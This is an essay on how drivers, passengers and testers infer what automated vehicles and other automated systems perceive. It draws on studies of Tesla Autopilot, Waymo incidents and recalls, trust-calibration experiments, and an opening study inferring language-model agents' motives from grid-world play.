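A larger study of language-model agents found a wide gap between how easily motives and values could be inferred from behavior. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character combined one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Separate programs tried to identify each character's motive and outlook from about 10,000 episodes of play.

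| | Motive | Moral outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 11% |
| Accuracy achieved | 98–100% | 34% |
| Share of available information recovered | 97% | 16.3% |

Starace and Soule call the outlooks "belief systems", but these are values, not beliefs about what is nearby. The study therefore does not measure how well anyone can infer perception, but it does show how much harder inference is when different internal states lead to the same action. A character that seeks wealth keeps picking up valuables, but one that helps a stranger may do so out of compassion, to follow a rule, or in the hope of a favour. In one episode, the model played a chaotic evil character and reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, much as a good character might.

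It is unclear whether the 34% accuracy reflects missing information or weak classifiers. Starace and Soule raised the share of grid squares with a moral test from 30% to 81% and also gave the classifier the characters' questions, but accuracy for one type of network rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. A different type of network reached 34%, so the first had failed to use information in the data, and a better network might find more.

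The classifiers also did badly on other models. When three other language models played the same characters, accuracy fell to about 60% on motives and to between 11% and 22% on moral outlook. There was no sign that the classifiers had stopped working. A program that had learned to interpret the behavior of one carmaker's vehicles could fail in the same way on another's, or on the same cars after a software update.

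### Choosing the test

An observer who can set up tests does not have to wait for a situation that reveals what a system perceives. ToMnet's 7×7 and 9×9 agents were hard to tell apart from their everyday behaviour, but only the 9×9 agents can see an object four squares away, so only they should react if it moves. To distinguish a car that detects pedestrians at 60 metres from one that detects them at 90, a tester could put a dummy in the road and drive each car towards it at a speed that requires braking to begin 75 metres away.

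The same approach can help explain why the car slows for only 60% of pedestrians. On a closed course, a tester places the dummy in the car's lane, where any reasonable planner would stop. If the car stops 98 times in 100, it detects at least 98% of dummies in that position. If it detects them equally well at the kerb, most of the cases where it doesn't slow are due to the planner. In the medical example, one patient who takes the second drug is enough to distinguish models A and B, because the models lead to different treatments for that patient.

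It is hard to tell whether a car that holds its speed has already detected a pedestrian who is standing still. If the tester makes the dummy step out and the car brakes, the car may have detected it only when it moved. A better test keeps the step the same and varies what came before. In half of the runs, the dummy stands in plain view for three seconds and then steps out. In the other half, it steps out from behind a screen at the same place and moment. If the car brakes after 0.3 seconds in the first case and 0.9 in the second, it must have registered something during those three seconds and used it. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 8 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Equal delays would be harder to interpret, because the software may have detected the dummy and then discarded its history, as Uber's did in Tempe.

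These comparisons work because only one factor changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to lengthen an agent's route to put the swap out of its view, and the longer route could itself have altered the agent's behaviour. They therefore compared runs with and without a swap at each distance. *LLM-IDEA* changed two factors at once. Its agents saw either one system or several, but those that saw several were also told that the systems differed in a hidden property. The paper acknowledges that any improvement could have come from this hint, and that a clean comparison would have kept the instructions the same.

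Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors combine. A car might respond correctly to a person pushing a bicycle across the road at a crosswalk, and to a person crossing elsewhere on foot, but not to a person pushing a bicycle across the road where there is no crosswalk. With five factors that each have two settings, a tester needs 6 set-ups to change each factor once and 32 to cover every combination. Each set-up also needs many runs, because a car that misses one test dummy in ten still has about a 4% chance of detecting 30 in a row.

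A driver cannot do any of this in traffic, so carmakers and test organisations have to do it, and repeat it whenever an update changes how the car detects people or decides to brake.

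## What do supervisors conclude in practice?

Drivers cannot run controlled tests, but they still form opinions about what their cars perceive. Airline pilots had a similar problem decades earlier, when autopilots began to do things their crews did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, helped make "automation surprise" the usual name for such events. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the user is wrong about which mode the system is in. For example, an autopilot may treat the same number as an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another, so a pilot who mistakes the mode can descend much faster than intended.

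Mode confusion happens in cars too. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), a Tesla driver finds it "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while showing the car that their hands are on the wheel. An electric car may slow by itself when its cruise control switches off. A driver who hasn't noticed that it switched off could mistake the slowing for a response to a pedestrian.

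A driver has much less information about what the car has detected than a pilot has about the automation's mode, which usually appears on a panel.

### Drivers' theories of what the car sees

For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 US drivers who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas. The drivers explained their cars' swerves, stops and failures to react with theories about what the car could "see". The last column of the table gives a rival explanation that the driver could not have ruled out from behind the wheel.

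| What the driver noticed | The driver's theory | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped among many vehicles and pedestrians and would not move | It senses everything and there is too much of it | It tracks everyone correctly, but its planner finds no gap it accepts |
| The automation struggled on long, empty roads in Montana and North Dakota | It needs more input to keep going | The lane markings were poor |
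| The car tried to stop at the crest of a hill | It cannot see the road on the other side | It mistook the crest for an obstacle |
| The car swerved round a deer but drove through large boxes and potholes | It responds only to certain kinds of object | It detected the boxes but predicted that they were not in its path |
| The car braked suddenly at 75 mph on a freeway | The shadow of an overpass fooled it | It applied a stored speed limit that belonged to the road overhead |

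One of the first two drivers thinks the car fails when there is too much around it, and the other thinks it fails when there is too little. Both could be right, because one drove a Tesla and the other a Polestar. But the first driver's only evidence is that the car stopped, and an overly cautious planner would also make it stop.

The theory that the car recognises a limited set of objects is more plausible, because perception software commonly sorts objects into fixed classes. Another Tesla driver made the stronger claim that the car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". The deer is a counterexample to that claim, at least for the car that swerved. A car that drives through a box may still have detected it, since Uber's software in Tempe ignored some of the objects it had detected.

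The driver who blamed shadows could have tested her theory by going back after dark, when the bridge would cast no sun shadow but a wrong speed limit in the map would still be there. Her suspicion matches many of the complaints NHTSA received about phantom braking, although the regulator never established that shadows were the cause.

The theories also covered strengths. One driver thought the car could extend a person's senses, for instance by detecting pedestrians he could not see when pulling out of a driveway.

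Drivers act on these theories. One avoided using the automation beside a crowded boardwalk, and another distrusted it in snow because sudden braking could make the car skid. A theory can keep a driver safe even if it is wrong about the mechanism, since taking over in a crowded place is sensible whether the car's weakness is perception or planning. But applying the theory in a new place can be dangerous. Someone who thinks the car fails only in crowds may relax on a quiet road, where it could miss a single stationary car.

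### Why phantom braking resisted explanation

When a car brakes for no visible reason, known as phantom braking, the driver has no deer, box or crowd on which to base a theory. One driver who looked for a cause and found none guessed that the front camera was having an "optical illusion" of the road dropping into a hole. He added that "we haven't really figured out the latest bout". Perry and Ammari suggest that these bouts may follow software updates. If so, a pattern that a driver works out one month may no longer hold the next.

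The drivers also got almost no answers. Only one participant shared her car's logs with Perry and Ammari. She lived in California, where privacy law gave her a right to them, and she had never looked at them before. Another pressed a button to send Tesla a recording every time his car jerked at the gravel road to his house. The car eventually improved there, but he could not tell whether his reports had helped. None of the 16 knew whether other drivers had the same trouble in the same places, which would have helped them tell whether the cause was the road or their own car.

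Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews with 103 Tesla users, in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, suggest that technical knowledge does not solve the problem. Three in ten users were engineers, and all came from online communities where owners discuss such systems, but they still described times when the automation switched itself off and they had no idea why. Some stopped using it for a while after sudden braking.

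Many of these users switched the automation off themselves because they expected it to fail. This is often the safe choice, but it leaves their expectation untested. A driver who takes over before every roundabout because they think the car can't handle it won't find out whether it can.

Passengers can help work out what a car is doing. For *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (2023), Momen, de Visser and colleagues recorded conversations among people riding in a Tesla Model X on the roads of the US Air Force Academy. In 17 of the 18 groups they analysed, people tried to make sense of the automation together, and in 10 groups the driver tested whether it could handle a particular situation. Three people may think of more explanations than one would, but they have all watched the same car do the same thing, so their agreement adds little evidence about what the car detected.

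These studies record what people believe, but none checked a driver's theory against data from the vehicle, so nobody knows how many were right. The accounts in both sets of interviews also depend on memory, and a driver is more likely to remember a stop that made a passenger scream than one that nobody mentioned.

### An object in the road

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers on what supervisors do when a car fails to respond. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the automated car's path.

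*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for 76 of these drivers and analyses video of their reactions. The test car was a Volvo, and a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. Sixteen drivers read instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. The instructions were to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, with objects in the lane given as an example of something the system could not handle. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder on the dashboard.

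The stationary car was a balloon, so that nobody would get hurt. It first came into view at a crest, about 206 metres and 11 seconds ahead. The lead vehicle hid it again about three seconds later, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about 60 metres from the balloon. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

| | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
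|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Met a stationary car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Met a garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| Reported high trust in the automation | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

None of the drivers who crashed braked. About half never began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel. They hit the car about as often as the bag, so probably few of them decided the object was soft enough to drive over.

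The test car's steady speed was a clue that it was not going to stop. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in the test, a car 60 metres from an obstacle has to brake at about 3.2 metres per second squared to stop in time, which a driver would easily feel. After another 1.7 seconds at the same speed, it is 27 metres away and has to brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who waited that long for the car to brake would have strong evidence that it had not detected the obstacle, but would then have to steer round the obstacle.

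Many did wait that long. Half of the drivers who reported high trust had still not begun to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers who reported low trust. Yet both groups first looked surprised at almost the same moment, typically 7 to 8 seconds before reaching it. The high-trust drivers seem to have noticed something unusual as early as the others but taken longer to conclude that they had to act.

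### Did the drivers expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but wrongly predicted that the car would avoid it. On this reading, watching the road and holding the wheel were not enough to prevent a crash, because a supervisor must also understand the need to act.

Follow-up interviews support this. Pipkorn and colleagues (2020) report in *The automation effect* that 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite having learned that it might not. About 77% said they had not realised that they needed to do anything, or had realised too late. Most of those who avoided the object had either not expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would.

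Under Bayes' rule, a strong expectation can survive contrary evidence. Suppose a driver is 99% sure that the car will handle the object. The car then holds its speed for a second, which is five times as likely if it won't handle the object. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 20:1, so the driver should still be 95% sure. The mistake is starting at 99%, because the half-hour drive showed almost nothing about how the car would respond to a stationary object. During that drive, it had followed one vehicle at a constant distance. The instructions were much better evidence, and many drivers gave them too little weight.

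The interviews don't show exactly what the drivers expected. One driver might have thought that the car had detected the object and would brake at the last moment, while another might have had a general feeling that the car was handling the driving, with no opinion about what it had detected. Better information about what the car had detected would help the first driver more.

Another weakness is that drivers rated their trust and explained themselves after the event, when some had just hit something. A driver in that position might naturally say "I thought the car would brake," whether or not they had thought so at the time. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. They also cite a 2018 simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler that manipulated drivers' trust and found more collisions when trust was high, so hindsight is less likely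 to explain the whole effect.

Attention may account for part of the result. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined how 54 of the participants had behaved during the half-hour before the object appeared. Three habits went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, and Pipkorn and colleagues reported it in 70% of those who crashed. An algorithm that combined all three was very good at identifying who had crashed, though it was developed on only 54 people and may do worse on others.

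Drivers who have looked away from the road for much of a journey can react late to an object at the end of it, even when they are looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that such drivers had stopped predicting how quickly things ahead should grow in their view, and needed time to start again. This is compatible with the explanation about expectations, because people who trust a car have less reason to watch the road. The experiment cannot establish whether drivers trusted the car first or looked away first.

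The setting may also have encouraged trust. The participants were Volvo employees, though none developed automation, and they were riding in a Volvo on a test track with a safety driver and a test leader behind them. Some may have assumed that their colleagues would not let them crash. On a public road, they would not have had staff in the back seat to reassure them.

None of the 76 drove the same scenario manually, either. Pipkorn explains that a comparison with manual driving helps separate the effect of automation from the difficulty of the situation. Although 55 drivers avoided the object, a few of the 21 who hit it might have done so even if they had been driving manually.

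A later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), includes that comparison. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when supervising than when driving, and were closer to a collision by then. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard. This fits Victor and colleagues' finding that the problem arises after the driver has seen the danger. The study did not repeat their experiment, though, so the 28% figure still comes only from one company's staff on one test track.

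Pipkorn also describes a second experiment, in which the car alerted drivers to take over. Seventeen drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself for up to 14 minutes. The alert came five or six seconds before a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a road-work zone. All 17 got through without hitting a cone. Because of the alert, they did not have to infer anything from the car's motion. But they had met the same cones on earlier runs, so familiarity may partly explain the result. A car can also only give this kind of alert about a problem it has detected.

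### The stop in Noe Valley

Pedestrians also draw conclusions about automated cars, with even less information than the driver has. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises an article by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop as he tried to cross at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross, so the cars may have detected him each time and predicted that he would wait, although it would be natural to think they had missed him. Fowler objected that the law required them to stop in any case. His complaint holds under either explanation, but an engineer would need to know which was right to fix the problem.

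On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with her father, Ben Fisher. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, draws on the San Francisco Chronicle to report both Fisher's and Waymo's accounts. Fisher said an automated Waymo car had been waiting at a stop sign and began to move just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed between them with her stroller, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo said the car had registered the pedestrians and was already stopped when he got the stroller in front of it.

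The two sides disagree mainly about the order of events, and less about what the car perceived. Fisher himself said that the car seemed to have detected them and was signalling that it was yielding to pedestrians. He did not wait to find out whether it would stop. A car standing still 4 metres away is consistent with either order of events.

If the car stopped after Fisher moved, it may have been responding to a grown man with a stroller, so its stop is only weak evidence that it would have stopped for a small child lying on the road. If it stopped before he moved, the stroller cannot have caused the stop. Even then, the car might have stopped for Fisher, who had been walking beside the child, without detecting that she had fallen.

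The car's records could probably settle the order of events, since they should show when its wheels stopped turning, when the stroller moved in front of it, and perhaps which person the planner was yielding to. Waymo has those records. Without them, Fisher has to rely on his memory, the people who shouted from the pavement, and a passenger in the car who, he says, reported the incident separately. He and his wife contacted the offices of the mayor and their city supervisor, and reports also went to Waymo, the police and the city's helpline. Maxwell mentions no independent examination of the car's data. Waymo's account may well be correct, but it comes from the company whose car is in question, and Fisher has no way to check it.

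Seven months earlier, a collision in Santa Monica led to a federal investigation. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a Waymo car hit a child during the morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, which can require a company to hand over what its cars recorded, as it did with Tesla. Fisher's case involved no such collision, and her daughter was unhurt.

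## How does inconsistent past performance affect trust?

Most supervisors cannot examine a car's records, so they judge it by how it has behaved before. This works if the car behaves consistently, or if the supervisor can tell when it won't. But the same car can respond quite differently to situations that look the same.

### Three cars on one track

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, compared three 2018 Model 3s rented from private owners in North Carolina. The same person drove all three on a closed track, switching on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, at 35 mph (56 km/h) on a straight with painted lanes. The paint ended where two sharp curves began, and the driver ignored every request to take the wheel. According to Tesla's documentation, the car should have alerted the driver within 0.4 seconds of the lane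 markings disappearing.

Each car drove the curves 10 times, and all 30 runs ended in a safe stop. But the first alert came anywhere from 43 to 1,255 feet (13 to 383 metres) after the start of the first curve. At 35 mph, that is 0.8 to 24 seconds.

| Where the first alert came | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 to 172 feet into the curves | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| 609 to 768 feet | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
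| 1,240 to 1,255 feet | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

On the same track at the same speed, Car 2 sometimes went less than four seconds without alerting the driver and sometimes about 24. Someone who had seen only its early alerts would have expected a prompt warning every time.

A late alert does not prove that the car had lost track of the road. All three cars steered round both curves with no paint on the road, so they may have been following the edge of the tarmac. The ten latest alerts came within 15 feet, or about 0.3 seconds, of one another, which is suspiciously regular. The first alert shows the same message as Tesla's routine reminder to hold the wheel, so a timer might have triggered some of the alerts. But the latest alerts came about 28 seconds after the driver switched Autopilot on, and Tesla's documentation implies a reminder after about 52 seconds at that speed.

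The cars did worse on a test that looks easier. With only cruise control on, the driver nudged the wheel to make the car drift towards the edge of the road, where a safety feature should have steered it back. In half of the 28 usable runs, the car neither steered nor sounded an alert. Bauchwitz and Cummings point out that the driving tasks people find hard may not be the ones that are hard for an automated system. A driver who has just watched a car handle a 190-degree curve might reasonably but wrongly expect it to detect a gentle drift.

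The study can't show why the cars differed, because they ran different software versions and Car 2, which did worst overall, also had a newer computer. Car 2's owner reported similar trouble in the first hour or two after fast charging. Tesla has changed its software many times since 2020, so the figures don't describe its current cars. The figures do show that one owner's experience of a model may be a poor guide to another's.

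### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have been inconsistent at stopping for school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Media reports prompted the first federal investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), according to its opening summary of 17 October 2025. Five weeks later, the regulator emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

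In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. That version sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

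In the first case Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past. An onlooker could have correctly inferred from the slowing that the car had detected the bus, but wrongly expected the car to wait.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that "a majority" of those identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total is not public. NHTSA will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo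 Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The fact that most violations came after the fix is only weak evidence that it did nothing. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the fix, and about 50 more passed before the query opened. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. The true fall could be smaller if NHTSA stopped counting earlier, or larger if Waymo's cars were driving more miles by then. Outsiders can't calculate the change without the counts and the mileage.

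Even a large fall in incidents would not settle whether the fix was adequate, because Waymo meant it to stop the behaviour altogether. At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the car in the Austin case of 12 January drove on after a remote agent wrongly answered its query about the bus. From the roadside, this would have looked just like the fault that prompted Waymo's recall. Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them.

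### What a hundred successes support

Suppose a driver has watched a car meet 100 pedestrians and respond correctly to every one. How low can the driver assume the failure rate is? The answer depends on what the driver believed beforehand. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the driver can then be 95% sure that the failure rate is below

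u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

| Successes with no failures | 95% sure the failure rate is below | Average estimate of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

So a car with a perfect record over 100 pedestrians could still fail for one pedestrian in 35, or 2.9%. If it had failed once in the hundred, the limit would rise to 4.6%. A single failure should therefore reduce trust somewhat, without cancelling the evidence from the other 99 encounters.

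The record is much weaker evidence about any situation that makes up only a small part of it. If only five of the 100 encounters were at night, and the driver considers those five separately, the limit for night is 39%. That is probably too pessimistic, because a car that works well by day is more likely than an unknown car to work at night. But using the overall limit of 2.9% would assume that darkness makes no difference. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and the driver can't work it out from the record alone.

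Formal testing has the same problem. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) describes 148 tests of collision warnings and emergency braking on five cars over four calendar years. The tests covered seven speeds, day and night, and two warning settings, which makes 28 combinations. Spread evenly, that is about five tests per combination, and fewer if the results are also separated by car, target type or software version. Five successes out of five would leave the same 39% limit as the driver's five night-time encounters.

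The formula also assumes that each encounter is an independent test. A commuter who meets the same crossing guard on the same corner every morning has learned a lot about that corner but little about the rest of the city.

### When an update makes the record out of date

A car's past performance is evidence about the software that produced it. Even if Waymo's cars had had a long record of waiting properly for school buses before the August 2025 release, that record would not have indicated the problems that followed. The features that avoid blocking a bus had not caused these problems until Waymo changed the predictions that fed into them.

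The driver with 100 successes can allow for this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has changed how the car responds to pedestrians so much that the old record is worthless, and a 90% chance that it has changed nothing relevant. The driver's average estimate of the failure rate should then rise from about 1% to about 6%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 6%

The 50% comes from the uniform prior, which is pessimistic, since carmakers test updates before releasing them. A driver who expects a bad update to cause failures only 10% of the time would get about 2%.

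Under the harsher assumption, ten new successes would bring the estimate back to about 1%, because a badly broken car would probably have failed by then. A small deterioration is much harder to notice. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the driver will still see ten successes in a row about 60% of the time.

Drivers may not get even those ten encounters before they rely on the car. Car 2 had received an update the evening before Bauchwitz and Cummings began testing, and its owner had never used Autopilot with that version. Bauchwitz and Cummings argue that carmakers should reconsider over-the-air updates that affect safety.

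Changing a setting can have a similar effect without any new software. If a driver selects a mode that leaves smaller gaps or tolerates more risk before braking, the car may detect pedestrians as before but slow for fewer of them. Its past behavior is still evidence that it detects pedestrians, but no longer that it will slow for them.

### Right outcome, wrong reason

Many good outcomes in a track record would have happened even if the car had perceived nothing. Of the 100 pedestrians in the example, perhaps 90 waited at the kerb until the car had gone, so it would have passed them safely even if it had failed to detect them. Only the ten who stepped into the road tested whether it would stop, so the record supports an upper limit of 24% on the rate of failures to stop, not 2.9%.

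Another test by Bauchwitz and Cummings shows that a perfect record may not reveal what a car was responding to. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a mock construction site, where a yellow line led from the right-hand lane into the centre lane and seven traffic cones blocked the lane ahead. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all 20 of their runs, but Car 2 did not steer away in any of its ten.

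The line and the cones required the same manoeuvre, so Bauchwitz and Cummings could not tell which the cars had followed. An owner of Car 1 could easily conclude from these runs that it detects cones. If it had followed the line instead, it might drive into cones on a road where workers had not painted a line. Removing the line in half of the runs would have separated the two explanations.

The alerts did not settle whether the cars had detected the cones. Car 1 issued an alert in six of its ten runs, Car 3 in seven, and Car 2 in three, even though Car 2 never steered away. Bauchwitz and Cummings treat an alert as a sign that the car had detected the cones, but the confusing lane markings could also have triggered it. If they are right, Car 2 sometimes detected the cones and still drove toward them.

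Waymo reported that on faster roads, its cars could slow but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to drive through (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A passenger who had learned from many earlier trips that the car slowed when it detected a hazard would have correctly inferred that it had detected the water, but would still have been in danger.

### Does trust follow reliability?

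Lee and See's idea of calibration requires trust to rise when a system improves and fall when it gets worse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tested this in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, using a simple task whose answer people could not easily check. Participants saw an image made of blue and orange squares in a 51:49 ratio and decided which colour had more squares. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could keep their own or switch.

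The 80 people in the analysis each did 300 trials in six blocks. The aid's reliability rose from chance (50%) to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Every ten trials, participants rated how much they trusted the aid.

Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. Reliance changed slightly. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the improving group became more likely to switch to its answer, by about 2 percentage points a block, while people in the worsening group became less likely to, by about 3 points a block. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

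People's reliance followed the change in the aid's performance although their trust did not, and nobody had told them which answers were correct. They may have adjusted their reliance without noticing the change. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. They are always wrong when a perfect aid disagrees with them, but only 30% of the time when the aid that disagrees is guessing at random. If people feel less sure when they are wrong, they will switch to the better aid's answer more often without forming any opinion about the aid.

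Similarly, a driver who brakes whenever they feel uneasy may intervene more after a bad update, because the car gets into more situations that feel wrong. Their behaviour would adapt to the car's reliability while their stated trust stayed the same.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, repeated the design with another 80 people but gave them the correct answer after every trial. They expected trust to change with the aid's reliability. Trust again stayed flat, but this time it was higher throughout in the group that had started with a reliable aid.

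First impressions seem to have lasted through 300 rounds of feedback. By the final block, the aid that started out good was no better than chance and the other was perfect, yet the group using the first aid still tended to report more trust. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability in both groups, and more steeply in the group that started with a good aid. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign of over-reliance, but they inferred reliance from accuracy rather than measuring it directly, so this conclusion is less secure than the one about trust.

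The effect of feedback may also vary more than these two experiments suggest. Holland and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment without feedback, in which Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell in both groups, even as one group's aid improved. All three experiments changed reliability in steps of 10 percentage points or continuously, which may be too gradual for people to notice, whereas a car swerving out of its lane is more obvious.

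### Trust after a visible failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied that kind of failure in a driving simulator. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving took three drives of about 15 minutes on a simulated motorway. The car drove itself at Level 3, so they could watch videos on a tablet. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near either the beginning or the end. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

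After the first failure, trust fell by about 31% in the group that experienced it early and 35% in the group that experienced it late, which is not a significant difference. Ebinger and colleagues found that the early group's trust began to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second swerve and eventually returned to its earlier level. Participants also watched the road more after the failure, but this increase soon faded, and by the end of the drive they were watching about as much as at the beginning.

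Ebinger and colleagues see the quick adjustment as a sign of good calibration and the slow return of trust as a loss, because drivers miss some of the benefits of automation in the meantime. Whether the recovery was justified depends on why the car swerved. If a temporary fault had gone away, full trust was reasonable. If the car was prone to swerving, about 24 kilometres without another failure was weak evidence of improvement. A car that swerves at random, on average twice every 33 kilometres as this one did, would still have about a 24% chance of covering the remaining distance without swerving again. The participants could not tell which kind of fault it was.

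The time scale also matters. These drivers regained their trust within one short drive in which nothing else went wrong. An owner whose car brakes for no reason every few weeks might never fully regain trust, or might regain it each time and be surprised again.

### Does inconsistency help or harm supervision?

The best-known experiment on the subject suggests that an inconsistent system is easier to supervise than a consistent one, even though the supervisor cannot learn what to expect from it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for malfunctions and corrected them. Participants had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

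The automation's reliability was constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between these levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with variable automation caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation caught about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed it to complacency, which here means checking a system too little because you assume it is working.

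Automation that performed consistently seems to have made people complacent even when it missed almost half of the malfunctions. This suggests that they were responding to how predictable the automation was, not just to how accurate it was.

These studies measured different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

| Study | How performance varied | Outcome measured | Result |
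|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Alternated every ten minutes, or stayed constant | Share of the automation's failures that people caught | 82% with variable reliability, 33% with constant |
| Holland and colleagues | Rose or fell steadily, without feedback | Trust ratings, and how often people switched to the aid's answer | Trust flat, switching followed reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Rose or fell steadily, with feedback | Trust ratings and accuracy | Trust flat, but higher after a reliable start |
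| Ebinger and colleagues | Two obvious failures in a reliable drive | Trust ratings and where people looked | Trust and monitoring changed, then returned to normal |

Parasuraman and colleagues measured alertness, and someone who checks every gauge will catch most failures even if they misjudge how reliable the automation is. The two colour experiments measured whether trust followed reliability and found that it didn't. But neither had a comparison group with constant reliability, so they show that people adjust poorly to changes in reliability, not that inconsistency made their trust worse.

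The evidence therefore supports both views in part. Inconsistency can keep people watching, but people can watch a system well without knowing how much to trust it. Victor and colleagues' track experiment is also consistent with this, because many of the drivers who crashed had just spent half an hour with a car that never failed.

Safety depends on how many failures both the system and its supervisor miss. In the flight simulation, the better constant system missed 12.5% of malfunctions. If people caught a third of those, about 8% of all malfunctions went unhandled. The variable system missed 28% on average, but people caught 82% of those, leaving about 5%. The variable system therefore probably gave the better overall result even though it missed more malfunctions, but this does not mean designers should make cars less consistent.

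This happened because the variable system failed only 2.25 times as often as the better constant one. People overlooked 67% of failures with constant automation and 18% with variable automation, so variability helps only if it raises the failure rate by a factor of less than

0.67 / 0.18 ≈ 3.7

If a car fails to respond to one pedestrian in 1,000 and its driver catches a third of the failures, about 0.7 pedestrians in 1,000 are left unprotected. A less consistent car that fails for ten in 1,000 would leave 1.8 unprotected, more than twice as many, even if its inconsistency kept the driver alert enough to catch 82% of the failures.

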